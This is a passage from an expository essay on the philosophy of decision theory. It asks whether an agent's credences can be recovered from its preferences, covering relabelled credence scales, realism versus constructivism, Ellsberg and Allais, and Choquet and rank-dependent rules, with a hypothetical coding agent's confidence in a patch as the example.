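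Ten to a higher power is always a larger number, so the acts keep their order. Here are the four versions together:

| | *p* | 10*p* | 9*p* + 1 | 10^*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible event | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.26 |
| Partly passes | 0.3 | 3 | 3.7 | 2.00 |
| Passes | 0.6 | 6 | 6.4 | 3.98 |
| Does not fail | 0.9 | 9 | 9.1 | 7.94 |
| Certain event | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
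| Value of *f* | 0.6 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.98 |
| Value of *g* | 0.6 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.98 |
| Value of *h* | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.16 |

Utility keeps its interval scale when we take powers, so its zero has no special importance. For example, tripling every utility and adding 7 changes the values of *f*, *g* and *h* to 10^8.8, 10^8.8 and 10^8.5, but their order stays the same.

### A recipe for making more

All of these constructions follow one recipe. Choose any relabelling φ that gives each number between 0 and 1 a new number of its own, and let *c*(*E*) = φ(*p*(*E*)). Because no two probabilities share a label, there is an inverse, φ⁻¹, that turns each label back into the probability it came from. To combine the credences in two exclusive events, turn both labels back into probabilities, add them, and relabel the sum:

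*c*(*E* or *F*) = φ(φ⁻¹(*c*(*E*)) + φ⁻¹(*c*(*F*))).

To value an act, undo the relabelling inside the expected utility sum:

*V*(*f*) = Σ φ⁻¹(*c*(*s*)) · *u*(*f*(*s*)).

This is the act's old expected utility, so every preference stays the same. Applying any order-preserving transformation to the acts' values also leaves preferences unchanged, and often makes the rule simpler. For Zynda's scale, φ⁻¹(*c*) is (*c* − 1)/9, and multiplying the acts' values by 9 gives the rule with the subtracted utility. For the exponential scale, φ⁻¹(*c*) is the base-10 logarithm of *c*, and raising 10 to the power of the values gives the rule with powers.

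*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that people could measure length in the same ways. If a 0.6-metre plank had the label 3.98 and a 0.3-metre plank had the label 2.00, the two laid end to end would have the label 7.94. Carpenters who used these labels would multiply them where others add lengths.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use a stranger-looking relabelling than 10^*p*. Theirs is 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, with infinity as the label for probability 1. An event as likely as not then has credence 0, and the impossible event has credence −1. The coding agent's credence is 0.5 that the patch will pass, about −0.57 that it will partly pass and about −0.89 that it will fail. Its credence that the patch won't fail is 8. This credence function is sometimes negative, has no upper limit and isn't additive, so it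 breaks every law of probability. It still has a matching rule, because the inverse, 1 − 1/(*c* + 2), turns 0.5 back into 0.6 and −0.57 back into 0.3, so *f* and *g* are again worth 0.6 each.

Higher numbers don't have to stand for more confidence. If the label is 1 − *p*, the agent's numbers are 0.4 for passing, 0.7 for partly passing and 0.9 for failing, which can be thought of as degrees of doubt. The matching rule multiplies each utility by 1 minus the doubt.

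The recipe does require different probabilities to have different labels. Suppose a scale labeled both 0.6 and 0.7 "likely" and both 0.2 and 0.3 "unlikely". An agent with credences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three states would then have the same labels as an agent with credences 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. But the two agents rank *f* and *g* differently, so no rule based only on the labels and utilities could get both agents' choices right.

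### What is unique in a representation theorem

Savage's function is unique only among probability functions and only under the expected utility rule. The theorem therefore does not show that exactly one credence function of any kind fits the agent's preferences.

Meacham and Weisberg identify this mistake in an argument by the philosopher David Christensen. He proposes a norm: an agent that is more confident in one event than in another ought to prefer a bet on the first to a bet on the second for the same desirable prize. He doesn't claim that preferences reveal credences. But if an agent's preferences also meet the conditions of a representation theorem, he argues, only one probability function satisfies the norm, so the agent's credences ought to be that function. Meacham and Weisberg reply that many other credence functions satisfy the norm too. For example, if the coding agent has credences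 of 6.4, 3.7 and 1.9, it is more confident that the patch will pass than that it will partly pass, and it prefers the bet on passing, as the norm requires.

They also reject the fallback position that rational agents need only act *as if* they had probabilistic credences and maximized expected utility. That position only requires preferences to meet the theorem's conditions, which the argument already assumed. It gives no reason to prefer a theory of rational belief with additive credences to one without them, as long as each theory comes with a decision rule that yields acceptable preferences.

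Of the theorem's two restrictions, the expected utility rule excludes far more credence functions than the laws of probability do. In *Precise Credences*, the philosopher Titelbaum presents a result he developed with Lara Buchak. It assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility but allows its credences to be any numbers. If the agent's preferences meet certain conditions and better outcomes have higher utilities, its credences must be a probability function multiplied by some positive number. So an observer who keeps the expected utility rule and drops the laws of probability gains only the freedom to choose the unit in which credence is measured. Of the constructions in the table, the result allows 10*p* and excludes 9*p* + 1 and 10^*p*. As Titelbaum says, Zynda's rivals become available because an agent could maximize some other combination of credence and utility.

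Keeping the laws of probability and dropping the rule has a much larger effect. Under the expected utility rule, the agent's indifference between *f* and *g* rules out credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. But these credences put the events in the same order as the original ones, so they are a relabelling of them:

| Event | Original credence | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Partly passes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
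| Does not pass | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Passes | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Passes or fails | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Does not fail | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The impossible event keeps 0 and the certain event keeps 1. A rule that converts the table's values from right to left before multiplying will turn 0.7 into 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.3, so the agent will still be indifferent between *f* and *g*. Two probability functions can therefore fit the same choices if they come with different rules. Rules that include a risk function, which converts credences into the weights that outcomes receive in choice, can produce rivals like this one. If utilities vary with the state, the probability functions that fit the choices can even disagree about which events are more likely.

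### What survives relabelling

Suppose the observer considers only relabellings that preserve order, so that a higher probability always gets a higher number. These relabellings all agree on whether the agent is more confident in *E* than in *F*, or equally confident in both. The certain event keeps the highest number and the impossible event the lowest, although those numbers may change. An event never ranks above another event that contains it. If a third event excludes both *E* and *F*, adding it to each of them doesn't change which one the agent considers more likely. Meacham and Weisberg note that these principles about order, which go back to de Finetti, are weaker than the laws of probability but still rule out some competing theories of rational belief.

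Credence functions that fit the same choices can differ in their numbers, and in the sums, ratios and differences of those numbers. The square root of *p* is a useful example because it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. It gives credences of about 0.77 in passing, 0.55 in partly passing and 0.32 in failing.

| | *p* | 10*p* | 9*p* + 1 | 10^*p* | √*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in passing ÷ credence in failing | 6 | 6 | 3.37 | 3.16 | 2.45 |
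| Gap from partly passing to passing ÷ gap from failing to partly passing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.70 | 0.98 |

Multiplying by 10 preserves both the ratio of the credences and the comparison of gaps. Zynda's scale changes the ratio but preserves the comparison of gaps, just as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. The exponential scale changes both. The square-root scale even changes which gap is larger, making the step from failing to partly passing slightly larger than the other.

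For some agents, though not in the case of the patch, an observer can recover the probabilities from the order of events alone. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives an example in which the order fixes probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The exponential scale gives credences of about 3.16 for the first state and 1.47 for each of the others, but an observer could ignore these numbers and still recover the probabilities.

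Meacham and Weisberg point out that if only the order of an agent's credences is real, it makes sense to call the agent more confident in one event than in another, but not *much* more confident. It also makes no sense to call one agent more confident in an event than another agent is. They think such differences in confidence help to explain behaviour. For example, people hardly need to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

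The coding agent's choices reveal more than an order. On every scale in this section, it is indifferent between 1 unit of utility on passing and 2 units on partly passing. With *p* or 10*p*, that exchange rate is the ratio of the two credences. With 9*p* + 1, it is the ratio after subtracting 1 from each, 5.4 to 2.7. With 10^*p*, it is the ratio of their logarithms, and with √*p*, it is the ratio of their squares. So the observer can be sure of the two-to-one exchange rate, but must choose a scale and its matching rule before calling it a ratio of credences.

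## Are the rivals different minds or different notations?

Suppose six observers know all of the coding agent's preferences, and each reports how confident the agent is that the patch will pass. The first says 0.6. The next three say 6, 6.4 and 3.98, because they use the scales 10*p*, 9*p* + 1 and 10^*p* with the matching rules. The fifth says 0.7 and adds that the agent's attitude to risk makes it choose as if the figure were 0.6. The sixth says one third, the same as for the other two states, and adds that a prize matters more to the agent if the patch passes than if it fails.

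All six predict the same choices, so no further ticket can show that any of them is wrong. But they may not all disagree, since some of their numbers may differ only as kilograms and pounds do. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* sorts four positions by which reports they treat as equivalent to the first:

| Position | Reports that mean the same as 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Numerical realism | None |
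| Scalar realism | 6 |
| Structural realism | 6, 6.4 and 3.98 |
| Constructivism | All five |

Constructivists think preferences come first and a probability function is only a way of describing a pattern in them. Realists think credence is a real psychological quantity that doesn't reduce to preferences and helps cause them. Elliott defends structural realism in an unpublished draft. He says his list of realist views isn't complete. The philosopher James Joyce, for example, can be read as accepting 6 and 6.4 but not 3.98.

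### Nothing but preferences

For a constructivist, the six observers agree because they have all described the same preferences. On this view, a system's confidence is a convenient summary of what it would choose, and 0.6 is as good a summary as any. The view is attractive for AI systems because it requires no assumptions about what goes on inside them.

Constructivists also have to accept some odd results. The first observer says that the agent is six times as confident that the patch will pass as that it will fail, while the sixth says that it is equally confident in both. A constructivist must treat these as the same claim. Constructivism also changes what counts as an explanation. Suppose a user asks why the agent released its code without another round of tests, and the answer is that it was confident in the code. If confidence is only a pattern in the agent's preferences, this answer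 places the choice in the pattern but doesn't identify a cause.

Meacham and Weisberg object that preferences can stay the same while credences change. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident that one course of action would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. A representation theorem applied to his preferences will still give the credences he had before the blow.

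A constructivist can reply that nobody could have Moriarty's beliefs and desires along with Holmes's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply depends on a law connecting credence to preference, which doesn't follow from the theorem. A bank machine isn't a human teller just because it can be represented as one with a tireless work ethic. They argue that the missing law must be either an empirical claim or a definition, and that neither works.

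### Is the link a fact about people?

Taken as an empirical claim, the law is that people's preferences meet the conditions of the theorem and that the resulting functions describe their actual credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against this. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals which suggest that people often violate transitivity, the condition that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

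Christensen adds that beliefs affect fear and anger as well as preference, and that these emotions can interfere with the effect of belief on action. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, a person knows that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. An observer who inferred the person's credence from that choice alone might conclude that they thought the cockroach was dangerous.

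One can always save the theory by adjusting the utilities. Perhaps the shopper takes special pleasure in a 20 per cent discount, and the person in the room hates touching insects. But Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility has to absorb every habit, impulse and bias, it is just whatever remains of preference after accounting for belief. It would then be trivial that people maximize expected utility.

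A weaker claim is that the theorem gives approximately the right credences for people whose preferences approximately meet its conditions. Meacham and Weisberg respond that other theories at the same level of abstraction predict human choices better. One is cumulative prospect theory, in which the weight people give an outcome differs from its probability. Meacham and Weisberg acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility as a description of people.

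The weakest claim is that *if* someone's preferences met the conditions, the theorem would give their credences. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to saying that if people were perfect utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires. Nobody has met a perfect utilitarian, and a person could become one in many ways, such as by having an iron will or by befriending every sentient creature. So there is no evidence for or against the claim.

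This last argument might be weaker for an AI system, because one could meet the conditions much better than people do. Researchers could then study the kind of agent that Meacham and Weisberg considered too remote for psychology. But orderly preferences still wouldn't show which rule the system follows.

### Is it a definition?

The constructivist could instead define "credence" as whatever the theorem delivers. No experiment could refute a definition, but Meacham and Weisberg think this one no longer captures what we meant by "credence". Most people violate the theorem's conditions, so they would have no credences. Anyone who did have credences would maximize expected utility by definition, so advising them to do it would be pointless.

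They give the example of Jones, who attaches the highest expected utility to drinking the glass of aged single malt in front of him but pours it down the sink. Some puritan who maximizes expected utility would do the same, so Jones's behaviour can be represented as rational. If preferences only have to fit *some* probabilities and utilities, we have no grounds to criticize what he did.

These arguments are strong against using preferences to define credence, but they don't show that preferences are useless as evidence of it. Doctors can infer an infection from a fever without defining infection as fever, if they know how the two are connected. An observer of the coding agent likewise needs a reason to think it multiplies and adds, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

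If preferences don't define credence, it could be a theoretical notion that grew out of everyday talk of confidence, as utility grew out of talk of desire. Meacham and Weisberg favour this view, on which psychologists still have to find out how credence and utility behave and whether they are viable notions at all. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reviewed the leading attempts to reduce credence to bets or preferences and concluded that all of them fail. They take credence as primitive, which means that a theory of belief and choice uses the concept without defining it in other terms.

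Easwaran also starts from probability and utility and uses them to work out what an agent should prefer. His most basic requirement is dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one act to another if it does better in every state. The probabilities can come from Joyce's argument that credences should obey the laws of probability because of how this affects their closeness to the truth. Joyce's argument doesn't cover action, and Easwaran wants to connect the two.

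If this works, a theory of rational choice doesn't need a representation theorem as its foundation, and the objections to constructivism don't undermine it. But Easwaran reasons from credences to the preferences an agent ought to have. An observer who knows only the agent's preferences has to reason in the other direction, and still needs to know whether the agent follows the rule.

### One true number

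If credence is real, the simplest view is that at most one assignment of numbers represents it correctly. This view, numerical realism, implies that at most one of the six observers is right. Elliott thinks people new to decision theory often assume it because they work with particular numbers in decision tables or look for a number when they consider how confident they feel. It also fits agents that reason with explicit numbers. If the coding agent stored 0.6 and used it to calculate, 0.6 would seem to be its credence in a way that 3.98 would not.

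Even then, the number would depend on how the program was written. One program could store 0.6, while another could store 60 and divide by 100 whenever it calculated an expected utility. It would be strange to say that the second program was a hundred times as confident.

According to Elliott, Hájek's 2008 reply to Zynda relies on numerical realism. Hájek considers the objection that *p* and 9*p* + 1 aren't rivals, since the choice between them is only a convention. He answers that probabilism is defined by the standard laws of probability, and "a non-additive measure is not a probability function", though he admits this answer may be flat-footed.

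Elliott agrees about the definition but thinks it doesn't answer the objection. Credences aren't functions, just as lengths aren't numbers, so it can't be literally true that credences obey the laws of probability. Probabilism is sensible only as the claim that some probability function accurately represents a rational agent's credences. That claim is compatible with 9*p* + 1 representing the same credences, unless only one function can be accurate. Hájek needs that further premise, which is numerical realism.

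Hájek may not have been committed to the premise, though. He later allows that probabilism could cover any rescaled probability function that comes with a matching rule, as long as its defenders say so. This seems more like a request for a clear statement than a claim that credence has one true number. Elliott answers that the definition doesn't need broadening, because probabilism in its usual form never said that the probability function was the only accurate representation.

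### Only the unit

Scalar realists treat the choice of numbers for credence the way most decision theorists treat the choice of numbers for utility. Two sets of utilities represent the same desires if replacing one with the other, while keeping the credences and the decision rule fixed, never changes a preference. This is why utility has an interval scale.

The same reasoning gives credence a ratio scale. If the utilities and the rule stay the same, replacing *p* with 10*p* leaves every preference unchanged, but replacing it with 10^*p* changes some. With 10^*p* under the ordinary rule, *f* and *g* would each be worth about 4 and *h* about 6.3, so the agent would choose *h*. Scalar realists conclude that the observers who say 0.6 and 6 agree, and that the other four describe something different. They also think it makes sense to say that the agent is twice as confident in passing as in partly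 passing, and that its credence in passing is 60 per cent of its credence in a certainty.

Elliott accepts that credence has a ratio scale. He objects that scalar realists test a new scale with the old rule, a method that would produce absurd results elsewhere in science.

He uses length as an example. Metres and inches both use what he calls the additive format, so they differ only in unit. The carpenters who label a 0.6-metre plank 3.98 use a multiplicative format instead, taking 10 to the power of the length in metres. The slides for *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* note that scales in this format differ by a power instead of a unit. Using base 100 instead of 10, for instance, would square every number.

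Now take Hooke's law, which says that the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the stretch:

*F* = *k* · *x*,

where *F* is the force in newtons, *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *x* is the stretch in metres. If the stiffness is 2 newtons per metre, stretching the spring by 0.3 metres takes 0.6 newtons. On the multiplicative scale, this stretch is 10^0.3, or about 2. Putting 2 into the old formula gives a force of 4 newtons, which is wrong. The formula also gives a force of 2 newtons for a spring that nobody is stretching, because a length of zero has the number 1.

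Nobody should conclude from this that the new scale measures something other than length. The formula was written for metres, so it has to change with the scale. If force is also written as a power of 10, the law becomes

10^*F* = (10^*x*)^*k*.

For the example, this gives (10^0.3)², or 10^0.6, so the force is still 0.6 newtons. The spring behaves the same way whichever formula the physicist uses.

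An observer using the exponential scale also values ticket *g* by squaring 10^0.3. If the change of notation is harmless for springs, it is hard to see why it should make the agent a different one.

### What all the scales have in common

Before Elliott, Zynda had suggested another way to treat *p* and 9*p* + 1 as the same credences. On this view, which he called weak realism, the real features of credence are at most those that the two functions share. To be consistent, he said, one must include every credence function that yields the same preferences when combined in some way with some values. He thought that these functions would agree only on how they rank propositions, so degree of belief would become "a purely ordinal notion". The question "how confident is this system?" would then have only comparative answers, such as "more confident that the patch will pass than that it will partly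 pass".

Despite its name, Zynda's view is close to constructivism. He combined it with the philosopher Patrick Maher's idea that attributing probabilities and utilities to people is essentially a way of interpreting their preferences. Elliott suggests that by "ordinal" Zynda may have meant only that the real features aren't numerical, in which case they could include more than order. But most later writers have taken him to mean order alone.

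Meacham and Weisberg argue that merely ordering events by confidence leaves too much out, including the everyday idea of being much more confident in one thing than another. They also mention a well-known puzzle about evidence. Seeing a white shoe seems to support the claim that all ravens are black, since the shoe is neither black nor a raven. The standard solution in terms of credence is that it does, but only by a tiny amount, and an order of events contains no amounts. They add that the reasons for believing in the order, such as its success in explaining behaviour, are equally good reasons for believing that differences in confidence have sizes.

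If every function that fits the preferences counts, looking for what they all share won't recover even the order of the states. The scale of doubt, 1 − *p*, reverses that order, and the sixth observer's report loses it entirely by giving all three states the same credence.

Elliott thinks the search for shared features is a mistake. The metre scale and its multiplicative version don't share addition, but adding metres is still meaningful. People express the same thing on the multiplicative scale by multiplying. Similarly, "twice as confident" is meaningful for *p*, where it means that one number is double the other. On the exponential scale, it means that one number is the square of the other.

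### The structural test

Telling a change of format from a change of subject therefore requires another test. The test in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares whole theories instead of descriptions of a single agent. Elliott defines a decision theory as having a formula for the value of an act, a rule for how preferences depend on those values, and limits on which functions the formula can use.

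Expected utility theory allows any probability function to be paired with any utility function. An agent with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 might want a working patch or not care about one, and an agent that wants one might have quite different credences. For a realist, this freedom reflects the idea that confidence and desire are independent causes of preference.

In the simple case, where two theories have the same number of independent ingredients, Elliott says that they have the same structure if they meet two conditions:

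- **Pointwise correspondence.** A single relabelling turns every credence in one theory into its counterpart in the other, event by event. Another relabelling does the same for utilities. Different numbers always get different labels.
- **Preference determination.** A pair of credence and utility functions goes with a preference ordering in one theory if and only if the relabelled pair goes with the same ordering in the other.

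The second condition applies to every pair of functions the theory allows, not only the coding agent's. Two descriptions of the agent then mean the same thing if the relabellings turn one into the other.

The exponential scale passes. It relabels each credence *x* as 10^*x* and leaves the utilities unchanged. For any credences and utilities, raising each new credence to the power of its utility and multiplying the results ranks acts in the same order as adding the products of the original credences and utilities. The constraints on the functions also correspond. Additivity guarantees that an act's value doesn't depend on how finely someone divides the events, and multiplication guarantees the same on the new scale.

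The requirement that probabilities are never negative becomes the requirement that credences are never below 1. The exponential theory needs this because otherwise a better prize could make an act worse. If one state had a credence of 0.5 and the others had credences above 1, raising the prize in that state from 1 to 2 would lower its factor from 0.5 to 0.25.

The scales 10*p* and 9*p* + 1 pass for the same reason, and so does any other scale made by relabelling the probabilities and undoing the change inside the rule. The first four observers therefore agree.

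The fifth observer's theory has an extra ingredient, a risk function, so Elliott extends the test to let one ingredient correspond to several. The usual way to translate expected utility theory into this richer theory is to keep the agent's credences and add a neutral risk function, which changes nothing. The first observer's report then becomes "0.6, with a neutral attitude to risk". The fifth observer reports "0.7, with an attitude to risk that isn't neutral", so the two observers are describing different minds.

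Elliott also considers a second translation, in which the fifth observer's credence function and risk function together make up what the first observer calls credence. Both reports could then be true, with the fifth observer's giving more detail about how the agent works. But the 0.7 alone still wouldn't mean the same as the 0.6, because it would be only one of the two components.

The disagreement arises because the fifth observer treats the conversion between 0.6 and 0.7 as a fact about this agent, and allows that another agent with the same credences might have a different attitude to risk. If the observer wrote 0.7 in place of 0.6 for every agent, and always converted it back before calculating, 0.7 would be just another notation for 0.6.

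The sixth observer's report fails for a simpler reason. In expected utility theory, a prize has the same utility in every state. With a credence of one third in each state, the report fits the agent's choices only if a prize of utility 1 counts as 1.8 when the patch passes, 0.9 when it partly passes and 0.3 when it fails. Relabelling can't turn one utility into three, so the report doesn't meet the first condition.

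Elliott's test is not purely mathematical, because it relies on some judgement about how to match the parts of two theories. He concedes that artificial ways of matching them might make other pairs of theories count as the same, but he regards such a result as a formal curiosity if the matching makes no sense. This seems reasonable for the coding agent, where it is natural to match a prize with the same prize in each state.

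A structural realist thinks "how confident is this system?" has a real answer, and that 0.6, 6, 6.4 and 3.98 can all express it if the listener knows the scale. But the test only shows which reports agree, not which are true, so the observers still have three incompatible accounts of the agent, with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and one third on the ordinary scale. To choose among them, they need to know whether the agent has its own attitude to risk and whether it values the same prize differently in different states.

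## Can choices separate confidence from attitude to risk?

The fifth observer put the coding agent's credence in passing at 0.7 and said that its attitude to risk made it choose as if the figure were 0.6. Expected utility already fitted the agent's choices, so the observer had no reason to bring in risk. But people sometimes make choices that don't fit expected utility, and theorists have developed rules with additional factors to describe them. An observer who uses one of these rules has to work out whether an agent that turns down a bet on its own patch doubts the patch or just dislikes the risk.

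### Ellsberg's two urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that makes it hard to infer even which events a person considers more likely. Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, gives a version with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the player knows nothing about the mix in urn B. The player names an urn and a colour, draws a ball from that urn, and wins $10 if the colour matches. Gilboa reports the claim that most people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to draw from urn A.

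No probability function fits these preferences. Every bet has the same two prizes, so a player who would rather bet on red from A than on red from B must give red from A the higher probability. The same goes for black. The two probabilities for urn A would then add up to more than the two for urn B, but each pair has to add up to 1. This holds whatever $10 is worth to the player, so changing the utilities doesn't help.

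These preferences also break Savage's condition that an outcome two acts share in some state doesn't affect which act the agent prefers. The bets on red from A and red from B have the same outcome when the two balls match in colour. By that condition, the player who prefers the bet on A must prefer winning when A's ball is red and B's is black to winning when A's is black and B's is red. The two bets on black also have the same outcome when the balls match, but there the preference for urn A implies the opposite.

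A coding agent could treat its patch like urn B. It might prefer betting on heads to betting that the patch passes, and betting on tails to betting that the patch fails, because it knows the coin is fair but has little evidence about the patch. One response is to give up on assigning a probability to the patch passing. In *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains*, Kopylov (2003) derives probabilities from choices for a limited set of risky events, which the observer can specify in advance or identify from the choices. This approach would assign probabilities to draws from urn A but not to draws from urn B.

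### Credences that need not add

In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), the economist David Schmeidler kept a number for every event but dropped the requirement that the numbers for mutually exclusive events add up. His theory uses what later writers call a capacity, a credence function that gives the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1, and never gives an event a lower number than any event it contains. A capacity could give each colour 0.5 in urn A and 0.4 in urn B, which fits Ellsberg's choices.

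Now imagine a second coding agent, more cautious than the first, with this capacity:

| Event | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Fails | 0.01 |
| Partly passes | 0.09 |
| Does not pass | 0.16 |
| Passes | 0.36 |
| Passes or fails | 0.49 |
| Does not fail | 0.81 |

As with Zynda's credences, multiplying and adding would give some tickets two values. A ticket that pays 1 if the patch doesn't fail would be worth 0.81 as a bet on one event and 0.45 as a bet on two. If the agent always used the largest event on which the prize is constant, each ticket would have one value, but improving a ticket could lower its value. For example, if the prize for passing rose from 1 to 1.1, the agent would have to use two events, and the ticket's value would fall from 0.81 to 0.486.

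Schmeidler and Gilboa use a rule based on an integral that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. It builds up an act's value in steps, starting from the worst outcome. Suppose a ticket pays 5 if the patch passes, 2 if it partly passes and 1 if it fails. The agent gets at least 1 whatever happens. It gets at least 1 more if the patch doesn't fail, and another 3 if the patch passes. The value of the ticket is therefore

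1 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.36 × 3 = 2.89.

With the first agent's probabilities, the same steps give 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.7, which is the ticket's ordinary expected utility. In general, list an act's utilities from best to worst as *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, and call the events on which they occur *E*₁, *E*₂, …, *E*ₙ. The rule, known as Choquet expected utility, is

*V*(*f*) = *u*ₙ + Σ *c*(*E*₁ or … or *E*ᵢ) · (*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₊₁), summed over *i* from 1 to *n* − 1.

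An equivalent method gives each state a weight, multiplies and adds. The weights always add up to 1, but they depend on which states have the better prizes:

| Ticket | Weight on passing | Weight on partly passing | Weight on failing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 5, 2, 1 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 2.89 |
| Pays 1, 2, 5 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.19 |

Failing has a weight of 0.19 when it brings the worst prize and 0.01 when it brings the best. Gilboa takes Ellsberg's example to show that an event's weight can depend in this way on which other events bring better or worse outcomes.

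### What the theorems prove

Two acts are comonotonic if they never rank two states in opposite orders. The tickets that pay 5, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 5 are not comonotonic, because the first pays most in the state where the second pays least. Choquet's rule applies the same weights to comonotonic acts, so an agent that follows it behaves like an expected utility maximizer as long as it compares only acts that are comonotonic with each other.

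Expected utility theory requires that if an agent prefers *f* to *g*, it also prefers a mixture of *f* and *h* to a mixture of *g* and *h* in the same proportions. Schmeidler's main axiom, in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, requires this only when the three acts are comonotonic, meaning that no two of them rank any pair of states in opposite orders. This allows for hedging. If a player mixes the bets on red and black from urn B half and half, they have a half chance of $10 whichever ball is drawn. The mixture is as good as a bet on urn A, so it is better than either urn B bet alone.

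Schmeidler proves that if preferences meet this axiom and a few standard ones, a utility function and exactly one capacity describe them under Choquet's rule. In his setup, an act's outcomes can be lotteries with known chances. Gilboa does without known chances and proves that his axioms hold if and only if a bounded utility function and a capacity without gaps describe the preferences. The capacity is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

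Gilboa needs at least three outcomes that the agent ranks differently, while Savage needs only two. With two outcomes, every act is a bet on some event, so preferences show only which of two events has the higher capacity. Squaring every capacity would leave that order unchanged. Savage could still find the numbers by dividing the states into equally likely parts and adding up their probabilities, but capacities don't have to add up this way. A third outcome lets the observer compare an improvement on one event with an improvement on another.

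As with Savage's theorem, the result is unique only under the assumed rule. If the cautious agent follows Choquet's rule, its capacity for passing is 0.36. The theorems don't show that it is 36 per cent confident, because another rule could split the 0.36 into confidence and something else.

### Adding an attitude to risk

Another famous pattern of choices suggests what that other factor could be. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth, 2023) describes a 1953 example from the economist Maurice Allais. Some people prefer a million dollars for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million.

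We can set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and of winning one million at 1, and call the utility of winning five million *k*. Under expected utility, the first preference requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10*k*, so 0.10*k* must be less than 0.11. The second requires 0.10*k* to be more than 0.11. No value of *k* satisfies both, and the observer can't attribute this conflict to mistaken probabilities, because the example states all the chances.

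The economist John Quiggin in 1982, and later Lara Buchak, described agents like these with a separate risk function *r*, which gives 0 for 0 and 1 for 1 and rises continuously in between. The rank-dependent rule is Choquet's rule with this function applied to each credence:

*V*(*f*) = *u*ₙ + Σ *r*(*c*(*E*₁ or … or *E*ᵢ)) · (*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₊₁).

If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the agent is neutral about risk, and if its credences are also additive, the rule gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², every chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts for less than its probability. Allais's choices then make sense, for example when five million has twice the utility of one million:

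| Lottery | Expected utility | Value with *r*(*x*) = *x*² |
|---|---|---|
| One million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% chance of one million, 10% chance of five million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of one million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of five million | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

A risk function can't explain the choices of Ellsberg's players if their credences are probabilities. Because *r* always rises, a player would still need a higher probability for red from A than for red from B, and likewise for black. So the players either have credences that aren't additive or have a special dislike of bets on events they know little about.

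### One weight, several explanations

The cautious agent's capacities are the squares of the first agent's probabilities. An observer can therefore say that the cautious agent has credence 0.36 in passing and is neutral about risk, that it has credence 0.6 and the risk function *x*², or that it has credence 0.775 (the square root of 0.6) and the risk function *x*⁴. Each description gives passing a weight of 0.36, and the same relationship holds for every event, so all three predict the same choices.

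The difference matters to a user deciding how to deal with the agent. Suppose similar patches pass 60 per cent of the time. If the first description is right, the agent underrates its own work and needs better information about its record. If the second is right, it has judged the patch correctly but requires a large margin of safety, so better information wouldn't make it take more risk.

The original coding agent has the same problem, although its choices fit expected utility perfectly. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general recipe for finding a rival description, which is to transform every probability and then choose a risk function that reverses the change. With square roots and *r*(*x*) = *x*², the result is:

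| Event | Credence with a neutral risk function | Credence with *r*(*x*) = *x*² | Weight on either description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| Partly passes | 0.3 | 0.548 | 0.3 |
| Does not pass | 0.4 | 0.632 | 0.4 |
| Passes | 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.6 |
| Passes or fails | 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.7 |
| Does not fail | 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.9 |

Tickets *f* and *g* are still worth 0.6 each, and *h* is worth 0.5. The ticket that pays 5, 2 and 1 is worth 1 + 0.949² × 1 + 0.775² × 3, again 3.7. Every other ticket also keeps its value, because credences enter the rule only through *r*, and *r*(*c*(*E*)) equals *p*(*E*) for every event. Under this rule, an agent that seems neutral about risk could be a cautious agent with high credences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* notes that the transformed credences needn't add, although most rank-dependent theories assume they do.

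### Is a capacity a belief?

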